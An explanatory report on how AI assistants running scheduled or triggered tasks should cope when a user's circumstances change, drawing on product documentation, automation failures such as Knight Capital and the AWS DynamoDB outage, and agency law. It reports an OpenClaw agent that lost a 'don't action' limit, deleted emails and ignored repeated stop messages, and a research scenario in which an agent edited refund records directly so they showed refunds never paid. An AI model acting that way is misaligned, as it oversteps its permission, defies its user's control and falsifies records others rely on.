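# How assistants should handle standing instructions after the user's circumstances change

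## What is a standing instruction, and how does it go out of date?

A standing instruction is an instruction that an assistant carries out repeatedly, on a schedule or on a trigger, without the user confirming it each time. A familiar example is a bank order that pays the rent on the first of every month. Since 2025, people have also been able to give such instructions to AI assistants, which are programs built on language models that can read a user's email, search the web and act through other apps. Each execution is called a run.

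A stale instruction is one that is still active although running it would no longer serve the purpose the user gave it for. A relevant change is a change in the user's circumstances that makes an instruction stale, wholly or in part. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. For example, Google's agent keeps every time-based schedule in the time zone where the user created it, according to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*. If a user schedules a 7 AM briefing in New York and then moves to Los Angeles, the briefing will arrive at 4 AM until the user asks for a new time.

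### The parts of a standing instruction

A parent might tell an assistant, "Every Friday, order the usual groceries for four, up to £120." The trigger is Friday and the action is an order. The scope, meaning how far the assistant may go, is groceries costing no more than £120. The unstated purpose is presumably that four people have enough to eat next week without anyone having to think about it. The instruction also rests on assumptions that go unstated because nobody doubts them at the time: four people eat at home, they live at the address the shop has on file, the card is the parent's to use, and someone will be in to take the delivery. The instruction has no end condition, meaning a state of affairs in which it would no longer apply.

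The Friday trigger rarely goes wrong. The instruction usually fails because an assumption behind it no longer holds, and an assistant that has stored only the wording has no record of its assumptions. The spending cap would catch a jump in prices but not a drop in the number of people at home, since a basket for four costs the same however many people are there to eat it. And if the assistant works out what is "usual" from past orders, then after thirty automatic Friday orders it is mostly relying on what it chose itself.

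Standing instructions often have no end condition, and the software makes it easy to leave one out. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* uses a recurring reminder of a mother's birthday, with the repeat setting at "Never end", as its example of an editable task. Other instructions imply when they end. "Let me know when my package is delivered" is complete once the package arrives, and ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can stop when such a condition is met.

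Length alone does not make a task a standing instruction. "Plan and manage my business trip to London", an example of Google's, may occupy an agent for weeks, but the trip takes place and then the task is finished. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of agents that do digital work, sort tasks by the point at which the agent's responsibility closes. Sometimes it closes at delivery: in AndroidWorld, a set of test tasks on a phone, a request to send a text message is complete once the phone's message database holds the right message. For an ongoing responsibility, Xu and colleagues hold that the task must also specify the conditions to maintain, the agreed interval, and the criteria for closure or renewal. The grocery instruction gives the first of these loosely and leaves out the rest. (Their category is wider than standing instructions, since it also takes in a one-off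 report that still awaits somebody's approval.)

A stored preference, by contrast, causes no action by itself. Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps* gives the example of a user who has told Claude, Anthropic's assistant, about having a dog. When the user later searches for hiking trails, Claude can filter for dog-friendly ones by default. If the dog has since died, the user sees an odd list of trails and can correct it on the spot. An outdated preference is more troublesome when a standing instruction relies on it, because the assistant may then act on it with nobody watching.

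### How current assistants run them

An early test version of scheduled tasks in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, already ran whether or not the user was online, according to Popular Science's *How to use tasks and reminders inside ChatGPT*. Few people seem to have noticed the feature. In June 2026, OpenAI gave it a page where users can view, pause, edit and delete their tasks, and Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, admitted to having only just learned that ChatGPT could run them. *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day* (Sood, 2026) reports that the new version, available only to paying users, handled one-time and recurring tasks and could also watch a topic and report meaningful news. In August, OpenAI opened scheduling to free accounts and let paying users start a task from an event in Gmail, the workplace chat service Slack or the code-hosting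 site GitHub, according to *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* (Bonifacic, 2026).

A free ChatGPT account can keep three tasks active and a Pro account fifteen. Scheduled tasks on paid plans can run as often as once an hour, and OpenAI allows up to 720 event-triggered runs a day across a user's tasks. Some standing instructions don't come from the user. Linking a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly finances update, which continues until the user pauses or deletes it.

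Anthropic added scheduled tasks to its Chrome browser extension in November 2025 and to Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, on 25 February 2026, according to its *Release notes* (2026). At first, Cowork could run tasks only while the user's computer was awake and the desktop app was open. If the computer was asleep, Cowork skipped the task and ran it once the computer woke, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork can now handle all your recurring work tasks*. In July 2026 Anthropic moved the tasks to its own servers, so they no longer need any of the user's devices to be online. This is more convenient, but it also removed a crude safeguard, because the tasks used to stop if a user fell ill and left the laptop shut.

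Google began rolling out Gemini Spark in May 2026 to testers and to US subscribers of its most expensive plan, according to Duke University's *Meet Gemini Spark* (2026). Spark takes three kinds of trigger: a time, an email that matches a filter, and news on a topic the user chooses. A user can have up to 50 active schedules. From 1 July, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), Spark could also connect to Instacart, a grocery delivery service, so it could handle the Friday order.

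The newest products loosen the form further by letting the user hand over an area of concern and leaving the agent to decide when to act. OpenAI launched its "dots" in September 2026 and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan in December. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) described them as agents that keep working across connected apps after the user has closed the chat. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes looking out for apartments within the user's budget among their "ongoing responsibilities". That job should end when the user signs a lease, wherever they sign it. Claude Duet, which Anthropic opened to a waiting list in October, is similar. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), it sends a short brief each morning, monitors the user's connected apps during the day, and messages the user only when something needs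 attention.

### What a run has in view

When a run begins, the assistant has the stored prompt and usually some other material. In Cowork, the prompt is the exact text the user approved at the start. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, Claude saves it as the task's instructions and opens a separate session for each run. Cowork runs can also use the connected apps, and in August 2026 Anthropic extended Claude's memory of earlier conversations to Cowork. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can draw on their own previous runs. Spark can use connected apps, past chats, websites where the user is signed in, and the user's location, according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*.

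Assistants don't always have access to the facts that would show an instruction is out of date. A ChatGPT task created inside a project cannot open the files stored in that project. Claude's memory leaves out sensitive topics such as health unless the user switches them on, which is a sensible default for privacy but means that it may never record a hospital stay. Even when an assistant has access to a fact, it may not act on it. Spark can use the user's location, but its schedules stay in the old time zone when the user moves to a new one. Experiments are needed to find out how well assistants connect such facts to old instructions.

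The user is not present during a run, so a question like "still four of you?", which they could answer in seconds in a conversation, may sit unread until Monday. Products handle this differently. ChatGPT pauses a task that needs approval until the user has looked at it, while a Cowork task that reaches a tool marked "Always ask" may wait for the answer or finish without the tool. Google warns that a user who is offline when a schedule runs may not be able to stop an unintended action, and advises against scheduling anything sensitive.

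Claude confirms with the user before it buys, Google has designed Spark to ask first, and ChatGPT's Wallet completes a purchase with the user's approval, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* when Wallet reached US Plus subscribers. So under today's default settings, the Friday instruction would mostly produce a full basket and a request to confirm it. The example assumes that the parent has let the assistant pay without asking.

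The confirmation step catches some out-of-date instructions, especially when the user is paying attention. But an assistant that asks a user to approve a £112 basket is asking about the basket, not whether the instruction behind it still applies, and a busy parent who has approved forty baskets will probably approve the next one. Many runs also have nothing to approve, such as a weekly summary of news about an employer the user has left.

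### What can change

The circumstances behind the grocery order can shift in at least six ways, and the next run goes wrong differently in each.

| Kind of change | In the grocery example | Effect on the next order |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose is fulfilled or gone | The family moves in with relatives who do the shopping | Nobody needs any of it |
| The facts shift | One child leaves home | Too much food, but the family still wants an order |
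| The change is temporary | The family spends two weeks abroad | Two orders spoil on the doorstep; the third is right again |
| The user cannot answer | The parent is in hospital | Possibly nothing is wrong with it, but nobody can confirm that |
| The user's authority ends | The parent dies, or leaves the job whose account pays | The assistant spends money it no longer has permission to spend |
| The surroundings change | The shop replaces a product | One item differs, which matters if someone has an allergy |

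Only the move to the relatives makes the whole instruction permanently pointless. When a child leaves home, the order still serves a purpose, and cancelling it would do more harm than buying a quarter too much. Two weeks abroad call for a pause, but problems can also arise on the return, when somebody may forget to restart the orders or find that old ones have restarted unasked. If a user turns Spark off and later on again, for example, the paused schedules resume automatically, including any that became pointless in the meantime.

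In the hospital case, the instruction may not be out of date. Three people at home still need to eat, and may need the food even more if the person who cooks is away, but the assistant can no longer check with the person who gave the instruction. When authority ends, by contrast, the food may be as welcome as before, but the parent's consent no longer covers the payment. The same is true when an employee sets up an office fruit order on a company account and then resigns, even if colleagues still want the fruit.

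These kinds of change overlap. A death in the household changes the facts and may also end the authority behind the instruction, and a stay abroad can turn into emigration. They can also look alike to the assistant. Three unopened delivery notices could result from a holiday, a hospital stay, a death, or a parent muting the app.

### Why a single request rarely has this problem

If the parent had asked for a single order on one Friday, these problems would hardly arise, because so little time passes between consent and action. Suppose, for illustration, that each week brings a 1% chance of some change that would make the order wrong. A request completed within three hours would run into such a change less than once in five thousand times. An instruction that stands for a year would meet at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%, and if the change is lasting, every later run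 is wrong too. The true rate surely varies a great deal, and it must be lower for a birthday reminder than for an alert about job openings. But a small weekly risk adds up over the life of an instruction, and the assistant can't tell from a single run how long ago the user consented.

The other difference is how much the assistant can infer from the user's silence. After a one-off request, the user normally looks at the result and complains if it is wrong. After the thirtieth grocery order, the user usually doesn't reply at all, which can mean approval, inattention or incapacity. Silence is evidence of approval only to the extent that a dissatisfied user would have complained, and users can't complain about something they haven't seen. Sood points out that ChatGPT users who leave notifications off will probably miss their alerts.

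ChatGPT may automatically pause inactive tasks, so OpenAI does act on users' silence to some extent. Pausing is a reasonable guess about what the user wants when the task is a news digest that nobody opens. But if the task is ordering groceries for a family whose only account holder is in hospital, pausing it would stop the family's food deliveries.

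## What has gone wrong when automation kept following old instructions?

Older automation mostly keeps running unless someone stops it. A bank keeps paying a customer's bills after the customer stops opening letters, and most customers would be furious if it didn't. But the same default lets a process continue after a change it can't detect, and the resulting failures have lasted from 45 minutes to several years.

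### Payments after a death

Pia Farrenkopf, a single woman in Pontiac, Michigan, left her job in May 2008 with $87,199.80 in the bank and made no deposits after that, according to AP's *Woman whose mummified body found in Pontiac home remembered* (2015). Her last withdrawal was on 25 February 2009. AP (2014) reported that her mortgage and other bills were paid automatically and that the money did not run out until 2013. The lender then sent warnings, got no answer and foreclosed on the house, according to CNN's *Mummified woman's auto payments hid her death for six years* (2014). In January 2014, two inspectors entered the garage and one opened the door of her Jeep to look for the registration, but they reported nothing unusual. On 5 March, two workmen who had come to repair the roof found her body in the back seat of the Jeep.

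Nobody knows when she died. The Express Tribune's *Authorities identify mummified remains of woman in Detroit suburb* reports that the medical examiner's office could confirm only that she was alive in early 2009. So the six years in CNN's headline were probably five at most, and the payments may have continued for about four years after her death.

The signs were plentiful but scattered, and each had an innocent explanation. Neighbours knew that she travelled a lot, and one mowed her lawn. Her mail went to a nearby post office. Her family was used to hearing nothing for years and then getting a postcard from Amsterdam or Las Vegas. The strongest evidence was in her bank account, where deposits and then withdrawals had stopped while bill payments continued. But no payment had failed, so the bank had no particular reason to look. Whatever the law says about a bank's authority after a customer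 dies, the bank first has to learn of the death.

The payments also helped hide what had happened. Once they stopped, the lender followed its usual process for missed payments, which brought workmen to the house fairly quickly. If Farrenkopf had paid her mortgage by hand, that process would probably have begun in 2009.

### Retired code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a trading function it had stopped using nine years earlier. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

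The function, Power Peg, was part of a program that took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. A counter tracked the number of shares traded, and Power Peg stopped once the count reached the size of the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which now had no way to stop. This did no harm for seven years, because nothing called the function.

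In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. On that server, the flag still switched on Power Peg.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't review them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began filling customers' orders and kept trading after those orders were complete. It made 4 million trades from 212 orders in about 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the orders were complete, but it did not send this information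 to the program still trading.

The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight then tried to fix the problem on the live system by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused orders arriving there to trigger Power Peg too. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

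Power Peg differs from a grocery order because nobody wanted it to run anymore. Knight had stopped using it but hadn't deleted it. The closest equivalent in today's assistants is a forgotten schedule that turns back on when the user changes another setting, which can happen in Gemini Spark.

### A check that had gone out of date

Automation at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had a different problem in October 2025. It checked whether an instruction was current, but did so too early, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

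DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, they look up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new plan for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently applied the latest plan. Before starting, an Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the one already in place. It then applied the plan to each DNS entry on a list, retrying whenever another Enactor was updating the same entry.

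On the night of 19 October, one Enactor met unusually long delays. While it was retrying, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every entry. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan in DynamoDB's main entry for the region with its old one, because it was relying on a check that had been correct when it started but was now out of date.

The second Enactor had just begun a routine clean-up that deletes very old plans. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and so removed every address for DynamoDB in that region. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying a newer plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Customers had trouble reaching DynamoDB for nearly three hours, and the resulting failures in other services lasted until the following afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactor automation worldwide while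 it worked on a fix.

The entry that the slow Enactor was about to overwrite contained the information that would have prevented the outage. Comparing the two plans again as part of each write would have exposed the problem. An assistant makes the same mistake if it asks on Monday whether the family is at home, then pays for the groceries on Friday without checking again.

AWS's clean-up and Knight's removal of the new code also show that removing something from a running system can do more damage than leaving it in place. Both removals were reasonable steps in general, but they were based on wrong assumptions about what would be left behind.

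### Jobs that nobody was watching

Amazon also used Claude to match author records with product listings in its shop. According to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, which drew on Financial Times reporting, the job cost $1.8 million and went 860% over budget, which implies a budget of a little under $190,000. Nobody spotted the overspend for five months, and the deployment failed.

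This case shows how long a process can run when the only warning is a bill, though it probably didn't involve a stale instruction, since Amazon's needs had apparently not changed. As The Next Web points out, faulty conventional code tends to crash, whereas a badly configured AI job keeps running and produces an invoice, usually once a month. Amazon described the case as one of a few isolated examples, and its engineers are now building automatic caps on project spending.

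Small jobs can also become expensive when they keep running. OpenClaw, an AI agent that works through a user's email, calendar and other accounts, can check every 30 minutes whether any task is due. Notebookcheck described a user whose agent sent about 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to an expensive model at every check, at roughly $0.75 a time. The agent made around 25 checks in one night, in effect to find out whether it was morning, at a total cost of $18.75. A week of these checks would have cost about $250. Checking before every run therefore costs money, at least when the check means sending everything to a large model.

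### Warnings that people learn to ignore

People often stop reading warnings that rarely matter, and Knight's emails are an extreme case. Stale alerts, which continue after the reason for them has gone, make this problem worse. For example, someone who signed a lease in March may still get a daily message about flats to rent. Each message is harmless on its own, but over time the person learns to dismiss whatever comes from the same source.

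A 12-day analysis at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore found an average of 350 alerts per bed per day, and 771 in one intensive care unit, according to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*. The paper also cites an older study by Lawless, in which staff of a children's intensive care unit recorded every alarm for a week. Of 2,176 alarms, 68% were false, and staff had set off another 26% themselves while working. Only 119, or about one in eighteen, led to a change in treatment, so a nurse could easily get into the habit of ignoring alarms.

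*Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* gives a similar estimate, with 5–13% of monitoring alarms leading to a clinical response. Nurses in intensive care face 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, and sometimes ignore them or switch them off when they shouldn't. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites a US Food and Drug Administration figure of 237 deaths attributed to neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004.

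Most of these alarms were not stale, because a stale alert was once right. An alarm set off when a patient's movement disturbs a sensor is wrong from the start. The hospital figures are therefore evidence of how people treat unreliable warnings, not of how many warnings are stale. But a nurse can't tell the two kinds apart by their sound, and someone reading a phone notification can't tell which kind it is either.

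Automatic responses don't solve the problem either. During the AWS outage, a monitoring system began testing new machines before their network settings had reached them. Healthy machines failed the tests, so the system took them out of service, then put them back when they passed. Engineers eventually turned off part of the automatic response. An assistant that cancelled the groceries at every hint of a holiday would make the same mistake. If it asked the parent at every hint instead, each needless question would make them a little more likely to tap "yes" without thinking when the question mattered.

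### When an agent loses a limit

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. The agent lost her instruction as a result and began deleting emails. Yue sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, the last being "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on until she ran to the computer.

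The story grew as people retold it. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told a technology conference that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Yue's screenshot supports a narrower claim, showing one command to trash everything from before 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. All these accounts go back to Yue's own posts, which show that deletion was under way but not how many emails she lost for good.

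Neither Yue's wishes nor her relevant circumstances had changed. The agent had lost a limit she set, and an intact copy of her instruction might well have prevented the deletions. A stale instruction does harm because the assistant still has it intact and follows it. The two problems therefore need different remedies. A limit can survive compaction if it is stored outside the conversation, for instance as a permission setting that blocks deletion. Claude Cowork's separate session for each run should also help, since every run starts from the full text. Storing an instruction faithfully would not help a family whose eldest child has left home, because the instruction itself is out of date.

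The two failures can look the same from the outside. If groceries arrive while the family is abroad, the assistant may have lost the words "not in August", or the parent may never have said them. The only way to tell is to check the stored instruction. Ignoring the stop messages was a more basic failure than either, because an explicit "stop" doesn't require inferring what the user wants.

### How often do users report failures to adapt?

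In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft and Georgia Tech tried to catalogue what goes wrong when people hand tasks to AI agents. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, covering January 2025 to June 2026. They first sorted 120 posts that described failures into categories. They then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, and checked its suggestions by hand. A language model applied the resulting 23 categories to the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

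Of the 6,623 complaints, 35 (0.5%) were about agents failing to adapt to a changing environment, and 863 (13.0%) were about agents violating an explicit instruction. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that agents kept running without making progress.

Users reported ignored instructions about 25 times as often as failures to adapt. This doesn't show that stale instructions are a minor problem, mainly because many of the posts came from coding forums, where a typical task is short and the user is often nearby. Mittal and colleagues looked for communities about administrative work and other uses, but found them small and largely inactive. The posts also end in June 2026, when few people had noticed ChatGPT's scheduled tasks and Spark was only weeks old. Few people in the data can have had a standing instruction old enough to go stale.

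The category covers changes that happen while a task is in progress. In one scenario that Mittal and colleagues built from real reports, an agent was processing customer refunds through a payment service when the company replaced its access keys. The agent treated the resulting errors as a glitch and began editing refund records directly in the database, so the records showed refunds nobody had paid. The agent failed to adapt to a change in its surroundings, but the errors at least gave it a clear sign that something was wrong, whereas a grocery order for a household that has shrunk goes through without any error.

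People can also complain only about what they notice. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, failures rated as more serious tended to be rated as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 across the categories. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants said they had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03), so Mittal and colleagues treat the Reddit data as a guide to the range of failures, not their frequency. A user who discovers a year of unwanted orders may well blame themselves for not cancelling and so not report it as the agent's failure.

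The classifier's errors explain less of the gap between instruction violations and adaptation failures. On a test set of 95 posts, it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. But even if it caught every instruction violation and only 62% of the adaptation failures, its lowest rate for any category, the true numbers would be 863 violations and about 56 adaptation failures, which is still a wide gap.

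The 0.5% figure may be roughly right for short coding tasks, but it is hardly evidence about standing instructions, because nobody knows how many of them the posters had running or how many of those had been affected by a relevant change. The trend over time may be more informative. Over the 18 months, the group of failures that includes ignored instructions and abandoned plans fell from 31% to 21% of reports, while complaints about agents wasting time and resources, or stopping too soon, rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users now give them bigger tasks. That improvement doesn't help when an instruction is stale, because the assistant will still carry it out.

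### Shared causes

Checks often come too early. AWS's program compared plans once and then relied on the answer, and Yue trusted a limit that she had tried only on a small inbox. Knight had a warning about this in October 2011, when it used test data for a weekend disaster drill and one of its trading desks was still generating prices from that data on Monday morning. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its checklist for such drills, but the SEC found that it still had no mechanism to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

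The next weakness is a lack of clear responsibility. Knight's emails went to a group of people whose jobs didn't include acting on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up also held positions from several other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Farrenkopf's bank, lender, neighbours and relatives each had some of the information, but nobody was responsible for combining it. A personal assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and payments is better placed to do so than any of them, but only if its job includes checking on old instructions.

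Several of the processes also had no end condition, so they ran until something external stopped them. Farrenkopf's payments ended because the account was empty, and Power Peg had lost its end condition when Knight moved the counter. Expiry dates are the obvious remedy, but they can also cause failures. In the AWS outage, thousands of machines depended on short leases that lapsed while DynamoDB was down, and the system that renewed them was so overloaded that new leases timed out before it could finish setting them up.

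Finally, each of these processes succeeded by its own measure. The payments cleared, the trades went through, and the slow Enactor retried until its plan was in place. Someone had to compare the result with the purpose to see the failure. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its trading program with those that had entered it. On 1 August, that comparison would have shown millions of orders leaving and only 212 entering. For the Friday groceries, the equivalent is to compare what the shop delivers with what the household eats, and an assistant that sees only order confirmations cannot do this.

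## What is expected of a human delegate when circumstances change?

Stewards, brokers and ships' officers have long worked under standing instructions from someone who isn't there to confirm them. Law and professional practice have therefore had to settle what these delegates should do when the facts change and nobody has cancelled the task. Lawyers call the person who gives the task the "principal". The delegate is an "agent" in US law and a "mandatary" in much of continental Europe.

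### Authority follows what the principal wants now

The best-known statement of the US rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow, although it isn't a statute. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), delegates have actual authority only if they reasonably believe, when they act, that the principal wants the act done. That belief must be based on what the principal has said or shown. An old instruction is therefore evidence of what the principal wants, and newer evidence can outweigh it.

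Section 3.09 applies this to changed circumstances. A delegate's authority ends, even if nobody revokes it, when something happens from which the delegate should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose a parent has given a housekeeper the Friday grocery instruction, and the housekeeper then learns that the family has moved in with relatives who do the shopping. The housekeeper no longer has permission to spend the money, and section 8.09 forbids acting without permission. A faint hint would not be enough, since the test is what a reasonable delegate would conclude.

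The test applies when the delegate acts, so a housekeeper who hears on Wednesday that the family has left has no authority to pay on Friday.

Under section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a delegate may do what the principal asked for or implied, plus whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Someone who drives a package somewhere for a principal may buy petrol at the principal's expense. Someone hired to buy rare books may sign a purchase contract, but not one that also gives up the buyer's right to a trial over an unrelated matter. By the same reasoning, the housekeeper could arguably order food for three after a child leaves home, because the objective was to feed the people who live there.

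That freedom does not let a delegate override the principal's own wishes. DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, describes an agent in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) as an extension of the principal, unlike a fiduciary whose job is to judge what would be best for someone. For example, a housekeeper who thinks the family eats too many biscuits has no authority to leave them out of the shopping.

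The family would probably still have to pay the shop and then seek the money from the housekeeper. Under section 3.11, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as an outsider can reasonably believe that the delegate is still acting with permission. A shop that has filled thirty Friday orders has good reason to believe that the next one is authorized. As DeMott puts it, consent given in advance continues to "lurk", and it can bind principals to deals they would by then rather avoid.

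### Telling the principal

Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires delegates to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know or should know, if the principal would want them or if they matter to the task. The principal can ask to hear less, and the duty does not apply when passing on a fact would breach a higher duty to someone else. A delegate who fails to keep a principal informed can lose the fee. In *Yelen v. Banks*, Yelen handled an insurance claim for Banks, turned down a $700 offer and then did nothing further. Banks ended the contract and accepted $700 directly, and Yelen sued for a third of it. The court listed disclosing all relevant information among an agent's duties, found that Yelen had failed in those duties, and awarded nothing.

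Article 1710 of the Italian Civil Code is closer to the problem of stale instructions. It requires the delegate to report new circumstances that could lead the principal to revoke or change the mandate. According to Cicconi (2022), in *Le sopravvenienze nel contratto di mandato*, most contract law on changed circumstances is meant to rebalance a bargain that has become lopsided, while this rule is meant for cases where the delegate has learned of an important event and the principal has not.

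With a grocery order, the user is often the one who knows that circumstances have changed. The parent knows that the eldest child has left home but has forgotten that the order is still for four. The assistant knows that an order for four will run on Friday but may know nothing about the child. A message saying "your child has moved out" would be useless and rather tactless, whereas "this week's order is still for four people" would remind the parent of what they had forgotten. Section 666 of the German Civil Code similarly requires the delegate to send the necessary reports unprompted, answer questions about progress, and account for the work at the end.

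### Departing from the instruction

Section 665 of the German code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, allows a delegate to depart from an instruction if the delegate has grounds to assume that the principal would approve if the principal knew the facts. The delegate must first notify the principal and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous. Austrian law has the same rule for commission agents, who trade in their own name on a client's account. According to JUSLINE's *§ 385 UGB Weisungen des Kommittenten*, a commission agent who ignores instructions owes the client compensation, and the client can refuse the deal.

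The Swiss rule resembles the German one but leads to different results. Under article 397 of the Code of Obligations, in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 30 March 1911* (1911), a delegate may depart from instructions only if circumstances make it impossible to get permission and the delegate can safely assume that the principal would have given it. A delegate who gets this wrong is liable for the damage. So a Swiss delegate needs to be surer of the principal's wishes than a German one, but does not need an emergency. If the parent is on a two-week trek without a phone, a Swiss housekeeper who is certain that the parent would want a smaller order can reduce it. The wording of the German rule requires the housekeeper to wait for an answer unless waiting would do harm.

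Waiting is harder to define for a task that repeats. Say the housekeeper hears on Wednesday that the family is abroad, writes to the parent, and has no reply by Friday. Placing the order would follow the instruction, but doing nothing would depart from it before the parent has decided, so "wait" cannot mean "do nothing". The German exception for danger probably resolves this, because German lawyers understand danger to include harm to the principal's property. Food worth £112 spoiling on a doorstep should qualify, so the housekeeper may hold the order. In the case of the child who left home, one person's surplus food for a week would hardly qualify, so the housekeeper places the order for four until the parent answers. Both results seem right, and they depend on how much the principal would lose before replying.

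Cicconi finds Italian law less certain when the delegate cannot reach the principal. The delegate must generally follow instructions, but following them exactly may harm the principal's interests once the facts have changed. Article 1711 allows the delegate to depart from instructions if they cannot notify the principal in time and can reasonably expect approval. It does not require them to do so, and a housekeeper who sent food to an empty house could still argue that they were following instructions.

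A delegate who has doubts cannot always drop the task. Under section 671 of the German Civil Code, delegates may resign at any time, but they must normally give the principal time to make other arrangements. Otherwise they owe compensation, unless they had a compelling reason to leave early. Quietly pausing a family's food deliveries would break this rule.

### When the principal dies or loses capacity

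In US law, the principal's death ends the delegate's actual authority, but only once the delegate has notice of it. DeMott explains that the delegate acts as an extension of the principal, so the principal must still exist. Under section 672 of the German Civil Code, by contrast, a mandate is presumed to survive the principal's death or incapacity. If it does end, the delegate must carry on where delay would be dangerous, until an heir or legal representative can take over.

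The US and German systems both protect a delegate who keeps working because they honestly don't know circumstances have changed. They differ only once the delegate knows. After a parent's death, a US housekeeper would have to stop using the parent's money until someone with authority over it gave a new instruction. A German housekeeper would normally continue the Friday order until the heirs revoked it. For groceries, the German default seems kinder and more practical, since the three bereaved people still need food. For an instruction to buy shares every month with the dead parent's savings, the US default looks safer.

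Under section 3.08 of the Restatement, a principal's loss of capacity ends a delegate's authority only when the delegate has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared it. A parent who is unconscious for a week after surgery has therefore not withdrawn permission for the Friday grocery order. Principals can plan for a permanent loss with a durable power of attorney, a document that lets a chosen person keep acting after the principal becomes incapable. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many US states have adopted, a power of attorney is durable unless the document says otherwise. The principal chooses the delegate and the powers while still able to, which almost nobody does when setting up a grocery order.

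Under section 4-405 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for US business transactions, a bank keeps its authority to pay after a customer dies until it knows of the death and has had a reasonable chance to act on it. Even then, for ten days after the death, the bank may pay cheques the customer wrote before dying, unless someone claiming an interest in the account orders it to stop. According to the code's official comment, banks handle too many cheques to verify that every customer is still alive.

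Section 4-405 deals with cheques and similar items, so it would not have governed every automatic payment from Pia Farrenkopf's account. The argument from volume is weaker for a personal assistant, which serves one household at a time and may already be reading that household's email. Noticing a death therefore takes it far less effort than it would have taken a bank clerk with a stack of cheques.

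Here is how the US and German rules would probably apply to a human delegate who learns of each change to the Friday order.

| What has changed | US Restatement | German Civil Code |
|---|---|---|
| The family moves in with relatives | Authority ends | Tell the parent; hold the order if the food would go to waste |
| One child leaves home | Tell the parent; a smaller order is arguably within authority | Propose a smaller order; buy for four until the parent answers |
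| The family is abroad for two weeks | No authority for those two orders; the text leaves open whether a new instruction is needed afterwards | Tell the parent and hold the two orders; the mandate stays in place |
| The parent is in hospital | Authority continues, unless incapacity is permanent or a court has declared it | The mandate continues |
| The parent dies | Authority ends | In case of doubt, the mandate continues until the heirs revoke it |
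| The shop replaces a product | Accept it if it serves the parent's objectives, so not if it contains a known allergen | Ask first, unless waiting would do harm |

The family's return from abroad shows a weakness in the US rule. Section 3.09 sets out when authority ends but does not provide for a pause. A sensible housekeeper would resume the order when the family came home, and a court would probably accept that the parent had wanted this all along. But the housekeeper would be relying more on common sense than on the text of the rule.

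### Standing orders at sea

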